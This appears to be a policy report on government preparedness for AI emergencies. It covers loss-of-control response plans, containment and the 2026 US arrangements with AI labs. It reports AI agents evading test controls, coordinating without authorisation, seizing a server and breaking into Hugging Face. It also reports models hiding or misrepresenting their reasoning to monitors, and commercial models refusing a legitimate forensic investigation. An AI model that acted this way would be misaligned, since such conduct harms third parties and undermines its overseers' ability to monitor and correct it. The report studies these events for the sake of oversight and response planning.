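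METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how much access to a company helps outsiders track its progress. Over 11 weeks, METR used internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, employee surveys and about 15 interviews (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the doubled pace of progress. Satellite images reveal almost nothing about better algorithms or AI agents doing research, so an agency that tracked only chips and buildings would have missed the acceleration.

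Even with this access, METR could not measure the acceleration precisely. Lorica notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when researchers included other companies' models. Testing may also become less reliable. Mills's sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for human monitors.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is the strongest. METR's social ties have not stopped it from publishing findings that were awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who have legal powers and report to the government, whereas METR works under terms set with the company.

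A British parliamentary committee ran into this problem within weeks, when it wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about the redactions in METR's report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026).

Regular access to companies' internal models would suit governments better than checks before release, and it has a precedent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and private information about how they used AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies planned to release. A government office with the same access on the same schedule might see something like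 Model 2.

### From a warning to a decision

Intelligence agencies assess evidence about a Chinese laboratory, and the Director of National Intelligence can put it in the president's daily brief or take it to the National Security Council. A warning from an American company has no comparable route to the president. It might reach CAISI, a senator or a journalist, but none of them can convene the cabinet. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face break-in, some two months after OpenAI disclosed it.

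The Oman Observer opinion article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes an AI risks council that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the frontier developers would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. This would make someone responsible for piecing together weak signals. But the companies would largely choose what to share, so the council would also need evidence from testers and whistleblowers.

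It would have to cope with false alarms as well. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a company crosses a dangerous threshold in a given month. A warning sign appears in 90% of the months when this happens and in 5% of the months when it doesn't. These figures are invented, but they imply that a warning would be right only about 27% of the time:

(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

If a second, independent and equally reliable sign appeared in the same month, the chance would rise to about 87%. But two signs from the same company report are not independent, because one mistake could produce both. A council could order a quick check after a single warning and reserve costly measures for cases where separate sources agree.

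### Surveillance and leaks

Closer monitoring has its own risks. Full access to an AI company's systems could expose its customers' conversations as well as its research. It could also help officials pressure the company for political favours, or misuse AGI themselves, a danger missing from Mitre's list. A government can limit these risks by collecting only what it needs for a warning, such as total compute, serious incidents, the abilities of the best internal model and the estimated speed-up from AI.

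Leaks are harder to prevent. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that it redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If one agency held such information from every frontier developer, the agency would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and a breach could speed up the race that officials were trying to monitor. A few cleared officials could instead read the evidence at the company and take away only their conclusions. That would reduce the number of copies, but other officials would have to trust their judgement without seeing the evidence.

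## Plans for detecting and responding to an AI emergency

A warning about an AI model is only useful if officials know what to do next. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several response plans. Most are for a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The plans cover roughly the same stages as plans for other disasters: detection, notification, assessment, a decision on who leads, containment, communication and recovery.

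*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would handle three emergencies: a model speeds up AI research until its developer loses control, a foreign state steals a powerful model, or a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps in how governments and developers would deal with a loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) analyses the different degrees of loss of control.

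Two papers discuss the response in more detail. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) begins at the point where people have already lost control of an AI system. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask which abilities a government would need across many kinds of AI crisis.

### The Hugging Face incident

Reality tested some of these ideas in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give the main dates:

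| Date | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity by agents in OpenAI's test environment | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over a server, and rebuilds it | The maker of the server's software |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and contains the intrusion |
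| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it | The public; Hugging Face has also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | Nobody yet sees the connection |
| 19 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved | Hugging Face |
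| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the incident | The public |

OpenAI told Hugging Face 23 days after the first of these alerts. KQED reported that Hugging Face had shut down the intrusion on its own days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI concedes that some of these signs could have prompted a faster response.

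Neither OpenAI's 21 July statement (OpenAI, 2026) nor the chronology in its technical report mentions telling a government agency about the break-in. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement but could not say whose agents were responsible.

Hugging Face's own investigation went better. It used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial AI models, but they refused to help because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand, which would be an inexpensive precaution for a government response team too.

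### Detection

Wasil and colleagues rely mainly on people to detect an emergency. They want officials to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month, and to place inspectors inside companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. Somani and colleagues put more weight on measurement, and recommend standard benchmarks and better tracking of compute. They point out that detection now depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking, and that models may behave differently during testing.

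The events at OpenAI support Wasil's approach, though not decisively. The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, and the responders traced the activity to the right test but failed to see how serious it was. An inspector with the authority to question the decision might have corrected that mistake, while a better tool would not have.

Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and argues that a response should still work even when detection is poor. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which would allow the most drastic measures only after officials had confirmed the threat with very high confidence.

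### Notification and emergency links with developers

In 2024, federal rules required developers of powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. Wasil and colleagues noticed that a company could still choose not to report a dangerous ability its staff spotted during training, outside a formal test. The gap has since grown because Trump revoked the order behind those rules.

California requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. LawAI, which analyses AI law, considers it far from clear whether the breach would count under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning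 shot* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents after the hack. OpenAI asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

California's deadline is also too slow for some emergencies. A developer must tell an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, but otherwise it has 15 days. A model that had escaped without yet endangering anyone could fall under the slower deadline, while Wasil and colleagues want the government to take its main steps within 48 hours of detecting an emergency. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a confidential channel for the reports. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, the state can pass them to the federal government after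 considering trade secrets and national security, but this does not guarantee that a developer's engineer will speak to a federal official the same day.

The proposals suggest that a faster link would need reporting and a shared definition of "loss of control". Somani and colleagues ask governments to consider making reporting mandatory, and they want governments and developers to agree on the definition. Apollo Research, which published Stix and colleagues' playbook, complains that lawmakers are already acting on the term without a shared, usable definition.

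OpenAI's reforms offer one possible reporting threshold. The company is writing rules that require staff to escalate certain behaviour, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, according to its severity. Agents had done both by the end of June. If a government adopted similar reporting triggers, it could learn of an incident before anyone outside the company was harmed.

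Wasil and colleagues want at least one hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and suggest adding these staff to existing lines at the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They also want each response plan to list contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and security agencies. For this to work, developers would need their own duty officers with the authority to stop a test.

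Wasil and colleagues call for regular government drills, and Somani and colleagues want developers to run their own exercises. A joint drill would be more informative because it would show whether a report made on a Sunday reaches someone who can act on it. The alerts on 5 July and 19 July both came on Sundays.

The government would probably need outside experts as well. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research reviewed the models' behaviour. In a national emergency, officials might want the same people, some of whom the company would already be employing. Agreements on pay, security clearance and conflicts of interest would take too long to negotiate during the crisis.

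### Assessment and leadership

Even an official who receives a good report may not know where to send it. Wasil and colleagues imagine a junior official telling a superior that a model can automate AI research, but the superior doesn't see why that threatens national security, and the warning goes no further. They propose an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the White House pandemic office, to write plans, forecast dangerous abilities and alert the president.

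Mengesha and colleagues would start by naming an existing institution to lead in each type of crisis. This is cheaper and quicker, but it may leave nobody responsible for an incident that begins as a laboratory accident and becomes a cyberattack. A small permanent office could decide who leads in such cases, if agencies had agreed beforehand to accept its decision.

Whoever leads the response has to judge how serious the incident is. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The scale from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues rates incidents by what the AI has done, while Gruetzemacher rates them by how much infrastructure a government would have to restrict. His approach is closer to the decision officials face, but he admits that the boundaries between his three classes are vague.

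He also separates accidents from cases where an AI deliberately undermines human control, because they call for different responses. Officials might struggle to tell them apart, much as the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise struggled to identify an attacker. OpenAI's agents fit neither category well. According to OpenAI, they were fixated on solving a test, yet kept finding ways around its controls.

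### Containment

Wasil and colleagues list three steps for the first 48 hours of a runaway research programme: halt development of the model, secure its weights, and bring together AI and national security experts. Gruetzemacher's plan covers what to do if the model is already operating outside its developer's control. It targets the things an AI system needs to keep running, such as data centres, networks and electricity:

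| Class | If the AI is resisting control | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down parts of networks and data centres | Emergency shutdown orders and splitting up national networks |
| 2 | Shutting off power and production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

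Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers for accidents, because they act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices plunge. If an AI resists, he wants officials to escalate step by step, with each step requiring more senior approval than the last, and to keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

He suggests moving to a higher class once the damage from an incident roughly equals the damage the measure would cause. This rule can be very costly when damage grows quickly. Suppose an incident has caused $1 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and a network shutdown would cost $100 billion. The damage passes $100 billion after seven days, when it reaches $128 billion. Shutting down the network then brings the total to $228 billion, compared with $101 billion for doing so at the start.

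Officials wouldn't know at the start that the damage would keep doubling. If the damage might instead stop at $1 billion, an immediate shutdown has the lower expected cost only when the chance of continued doubling is above about 44%. A better rule would therefore be to compare the cost of a measure with the damage it is likely to prevent, rather than with the damage already done.

### Telling the public and other governments

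The proposals are weakest on communication. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would declare an international AI emergency, and who would speak to the public while false messages spread on social media. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the breach themselves, five days apart, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That was tolerable for a contained break-in, but the public would need instructions much sooner if officials were about to shut down networks that people relied on.

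Wasil and colleagues want the United States to set up ways of alerting other countries quickly, and to hold unofficial talks with them before an emergency. Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends protocols that international bodies can activate without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. China might be able to provide a counterpart, since its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

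Gruetzemacher's plan depends on such arrangements, but he leaves them for later work. He acknowledges that no country acting alone could contain a widely distributed AI without violating other countries' sovereignty.

### Recovery

Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment too early. If the AI is dormant but intact, restoring its networks and computers would restart the emergency. He proposes restarting data centres in a limited "safe mode" until investigators have checked them.

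OpenAI's first attempt at recovery supports the warning. The company took the compromised server offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again by another route. On 19 July agents running on a different model regained high-level access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI had closed the openings it knew about. Its responders had noticed in June that agents were using the server as a message board, but the leaders of incident response had not understood this or its importance.

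Shutting down power or networks would itself cause harm, so Gruetzemacher wants countries to prepare food, medicine and backup electricity in advance. He argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the public can survive it. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a broader case for resilience, arguing that disruptive AI incidents may become a lasting part of life. Much of this preparation would be worth doing even if no AI emergency occurred, since it would also help in a storm or a conventional cyberattack.

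### Capability-based planning

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for those at the top. Mengesha and colleagues doubt that this works for AI. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Britain's security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than once in 100,000 years.

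Capability-based planning, which defence ministries already use, starts from what a government would have to be able to do. Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "compute". They choose scenarios to be as varied as possible, then put each capability through three yes-or-no questions for each scenario:

- Is it applicable, meaning that the scenario creates a need for it?
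- Is it deployable, meaning that a competent government could improvise it in time?
- Is it necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it?

They then score its effectiveness from 1 (negligible) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis) and its side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (severe harm to others).

Take their example of an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. For the United States in late 2026, the steps from hazard to gap might look like this:

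| Hazard | Required capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves the company's systems | Detect the escape within hours | Officials depend on the company, and OpenAI's staff misjudged an early alert |
| Only the company knows | Receive and check an urgent report | California allows 15 days unless people are in imminent danger, and its threshold excluded the Hugging Face incident |
| Several agencies could be responsible | Put one of them in charge | The Federation of American Scientists found no robust federal contingency plans in January |
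| The model is running on rented computers | Find the account and cut it off | The government cannot reliably see who is renting computing power |
| Copies are running abroad | Act jointly with other governments | Officials would need agreements made before the crisis |

The ability to cut off rented computers is applicable and necessary here, but a government probably couldn't improvise it. It might score 3 for effectiveness if officials acted early, and 2 for side effects because other customers could lose service. It would then pass the paper's "no-regret" rule, which requires at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. It would fail the "do-no-harm" rule, which allows a side-effects score of only 1. Officials who agree on the ratings but disagree about what to buy can therefore trace their disagreement to the choice of rule.

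In a pilot covering 13 of 65 capabilities, Mengesha and colleagues judged that governments could usually improvise only one of them. Loss of control was the worst case, with some scenarios requiring up to 12 of the 13. If a response needed 12 capabilities and each had an independent 90% chance of working, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time.

Most decision rules rank coordination, including with other countries, near the top. But mobilising institutions was judged able to change the course of a crisis in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI where it was in use. Naming a lead agency is therefore a sensible first step, but it would rarely be enough.

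The research team did the rating itself, with at most two ratings for each capability, so the percentages are illustrative. The method also provides no criteria for when to act, so it can complement but not replace the triggers that Wasil and colleagues want.

### Legal powers to compel action

If a developer refused to halt a dangerous project, officials would need a law that let them order it to. Several existing US powers might cover part of an emergency:

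- The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress renews periodically, lets the president give government orders priority and demand information from industry. Biden relied on it for his AI reporting rules, but it is a poor fit for ordering a company to stop.
- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in response to a foreign threat. It suits a stolen model better than an accident at an American company.
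- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wired networks during a war or threat of war. A domestic AI accident would not obviously qualify.
- Courts can authorise the FBI to act on private computers. In 2021 a federal court let it remove hackers' tools from hundreds of email servers, though such warrants suit a targeted clean-up better than a sudden national shutdown.

Gruetzemacher proposes dedicated powers to order AI shutdowns across the economy and control the allocation of compute. A narrower law could let officials order a developer or cloud provider to suspend one model for a few days. It would cover most of what Wasil and colleagues want done in the first 48 hours, and suspending a model by mistake would do far less damage than closing a network.

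### Containing a system that has already spread

Containment works best when it starts before it seems necessary. Somani and colleagues warn that it may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Wasil and colleagues warn that it may also fail once model weights are stolen or published, because a government cannot recall every copy. They therefore focus mainly on preventing theft and restricting the release of dangerous models.

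OpenAI had unusually favourable conditions because it owned the models, could switch them off, and had already identified the problem. It reported that the whole model family was shut down by 23 July, but then found another version still running, which it shut down on 29 July. Authorities hunting for copies on strangers' computers in dozens of countries would have a much harder job.

Gruetzemacher replies that cutting an AI off from large data centres and networks could limit what it does, even if some copies survive. But officials might have to maintain those restrictions for months. Michael Vermeer of RAND has suggested sending a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. Gruetzemacher points out that the hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, which could leave officials with two systems to control.

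He sees more promise in physical safeguards that no software can override, such as manual shutdown controls at power stations. These would make sense whether or not superintelligence arrives soon. But they would be an enormous undertaking, and he doesn't know which organisation could manage it.

### The risk of abuse

A president with the power to shut down AI systems could use it against a company that had refused political favours, or cut communications during protests. Secrecy would make such abuse easier, since the public could not check whether the emergency was real. American emergency law provides weak protection. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, and Congress generally needs a veto-proof majority to end one. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than four decades later.

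The plans only partly address the risk that someone will seize power illegitimately. Wasil and colleagues consider a coup by the leaders of an AI company. Mengesha and colleagues include scenarios in which someone concentrates power illegitimately, but they rate each capability by asking what a "good-faith government" would do with it. That assumption fails if the government is the one seizing power. Gruetzemacher says a recovery that concentrates power would be inadequate, but he also suggests that operators might need standing instructions to shut down critical infrastructure if they can't reach the people in charge. Anyone able to cut communications between them could then trigger the shutdown.

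Circuit breakers with published triggers would limit political discretion, though they could trip by mistake. For powers that need human judgement, Congress could require orders to expire within days unless a court extends them, and have an independent body review the evidence afterwards. The risk of abuse would remain without such a law, because a president facing what looked like a runaway AI would probably stretch an older emergency power with fewer limits.

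## US government arrangements with AI companies in 2026

Congress had passed no law for AI emergencies by December 2026, so the Trump administration handled dangerous models with requests, voluntary agreements and a power meant for export control. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces this approach to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities.

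Mythos came closer than any earlier system to Mitre's hypothetical model equal to a million programmers. The government did not set out a general policy until June.

### Mythos and the May testing agreements

Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said on 2 June it had added another 150 organisations. Early access lets defenders find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers can use a similar model. The newsletter Superintelligence reported that NHS England was taking the cruder precaution of locking down hundreds of public code repositories, and had cited Mythos by name.

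CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, when the office had a different name.

Under these agreements, government staff test a model before its public release, so officials learn what it can do and the company can fix problems. But the agreements are voluntary, so CAISI cannot make a company submit a model or delay a launch. On the same day, Microsoft signed a parallel agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute that was designed to cover more.

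### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026, the White House abruptly postponed the signing of an executive order on frontier models after it had already invited top AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order Trump signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The main change was to the time the government would have with a model. The draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order allows 30, while some people in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

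The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for powerful new models. It was to work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, decides. The decision rests on classified tests of the model's cyber abilities.
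3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, so that defenders of critical infrastructure can use the model early.

The 30 days run until the partners get the model, so a public launch could come later still.

Classifying the threshold can be justified, because foreign hackers could learn from a published one which abilities worry the government most. But it also means that a developer cannot work out for itself whether a model is covered. The threshold is also narrow. A model that could automate AI research would probably cross it anyway, because it would be an excellent programmer, but a model dangerous only in biology might not.

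The order also moved the centre of authority towards the NSA. It never names CAISI, which had signed its new agreements only four weeks earlier. It includes the Commerce Department only among those consulted, and according to BGR the May draft had left the department out of that group. A practical reason to prefer the NSA was that, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and cope with an encryption crisis. The NSA is also one of the hardest federal agencies for outsiders to scrutinise.

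Much of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers, and its measures are worth taking however AI develops. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening federal systems and to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. They also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

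The order doesn't specify what officials should do if they conclude on day 29 of a review that a model is too dangerous to release, or whom a developer should call if the model escapes. Its section on crime directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers. That section would fit the Hugging Face incident poorly, because hacking law generally requires intent and OpenAI's staff had not meant their agents to attack anyone.

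### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it supplies certain goods, software or technology to foreigners, sometimes including those inside the United States. Because the developer of an online AI model cannot easily separate American users from foreign ones, the controls ended public access in the United States as well. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

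On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. OpenAI said it had done so at the government's request, and Altman called it "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The episode showed that officials could quickly get a released model withdrawn under an existing law, which partly answered a question the emergency plans had left open. The same law would be harder to use against a company training a dangerous model or using it only internally, since the company would not be supplying it to anyone. Halting development, Wasil and colleagues' first step in an emergency, would still depend on the company's cooperation or on some other power.

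### The August framework

The administration presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House on 4 August. The companies present agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with the discussions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

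By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present a national security risk, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art abilities" or "national security risk". Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the company's own employees have limited use of the model.

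The limit on employees is the only reported part of the arrangement that covers models used inside a company. It takes effect only when a model is nearly ready for launch, so it would not apply to one like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plans to release.

The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models. This spares smaller developers some paperwork, but they worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exclusion also covers the Chinese models that most concern US officials, since companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba release them openly. A voluntary US review would have had little effect on those models anyway.

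In July, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The US government had held back both model families in June before allowing their release. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters, so its tests do not show how often the public versions would act this way. The results still show why a threshold based on ability is insufficient, since officials also need to know whether a model will attack targets that nobody told it to attack.

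A letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), signed by 28 organisations, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, which rarely agree. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

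### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without authority from Congress. Lawfare's October analysis also called the result a licensing system in practice, as did Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Thierer told Nolan that it looked likely to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

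The administration's order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". In September the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Both sides can be right about the text. The disclaimer bars officials from citing that section as a legal basis for licensing, but it doesn't prevent them from restricting a model under another law, as the Commerce Department did in June.

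The dispute is therefore about what happens in practice. The Center for American Progress treats the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat that made OpenAI comply two weeks later. The timing is consistent with that view, but the think tank offers no direct evidence of OpenAI's reasons. Better evidence came in December, when VandeHei, who approved of the policy, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

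The critics are right that the arrangement was in effect licensing, though it was, if anything, less orderly than the word suggests. Developers in 2026 had to negotiate with officials who kept their criteria secret, whereas applicants for a licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. The 2018 law behind the export controls also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

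Secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. The Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February over whether to label the company a "supply chain risk", so outsiders cannot tell how much the June controls were a response to that dispute rather than to the danger of the models. The Center for American Progress accepts that the controls may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it disagrees with the administration over safeguards. It wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Several pending bills also address safeguards.

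### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump announced a voluntary accord that six AI companies had signed, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as present at the White House meeting. It describes four layers of oversight, which appear to be internal company controls, internal audits, outside audits and board supervision.

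The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

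The promises might have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that publicly promised independent audits and then skipped them could face such a case, but any penalty would come long after it broke the promise. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Audits and board reviews might make an emergency less likely by exposing poor monitoring, such as OpenAI's failure to understand the alerts of June and July. They would do little during an emergency, because they do not determine whom a company must call, how soon it must call, or who can order a model taken offline.

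Also on 29 September, Trump signed the order that gave AI its new official name across federal agencies. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the change as a rebranding. On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Associated Press report in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

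The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which could give AI companies a regular way to get warnings to the president, something they had lacked. Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced Clayton's selection. But the force's announced task was broad coordination and outreach, with no mention of emergencies, and the members named with Clayton are better placed to handle consumer protection, military technology and hiring than emergencies.

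### The pause in cryptography research

Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models.

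The NSA asked the companies to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to crack encryption. The New York Times reported that the agency also wanted to limit further research to a small team that would coordinate with it.

Accounts differ on how far the companies complied. A Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), says all three paused, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google at a standstill in November. VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement says the companies have restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards against helping anyone develop new attacks, but it doesn't mention a pause.

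The secret held for months, but the public warning went badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the sequence of events. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack was impractical. On Wednesday the NSA, backed by eight large technology companies, urged everyone to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption. The same day, it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

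Two findings about encryption that made headlines in the same week were unrelated, the companies explained that Saturday. Monday's headlines said AI had found a problem in the new kind of encryption, and Wednesday's said everyone should adopt it quickly. The weaknesses the companies had reported to the government are in older cryptography and do not affect the new federal standards. By Saturday the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had fallen sharply. An unnamed US official told Caputo and colleagues that nobody needed to hoard food.

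Saturday's announcements were better coordinated. The White House promoted the companies' statement together with one from Clayton, who reminded the developers that they had committed in the accord to act responsibly. Clayton could thus invoke the accord to put public pressure on companies without ordering them to do anything, a use that its audits and board reviews had not suggested.

### Which parts of the response were ready

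The stages in the emergency plans can help separate what the government and the companies had prepared from what they improvised:

| Stage | What happened | Prepared or improvised |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models | Prepared; both test for such abilities before release |
| Notification | The companies told the NSA and CAISI | Partly prepared; the agencies had existing contacts with developers |
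| Leadership | The NSA dealt with the companies, and Clayton spoke publicly | Mostly improvised; the force was two months old |
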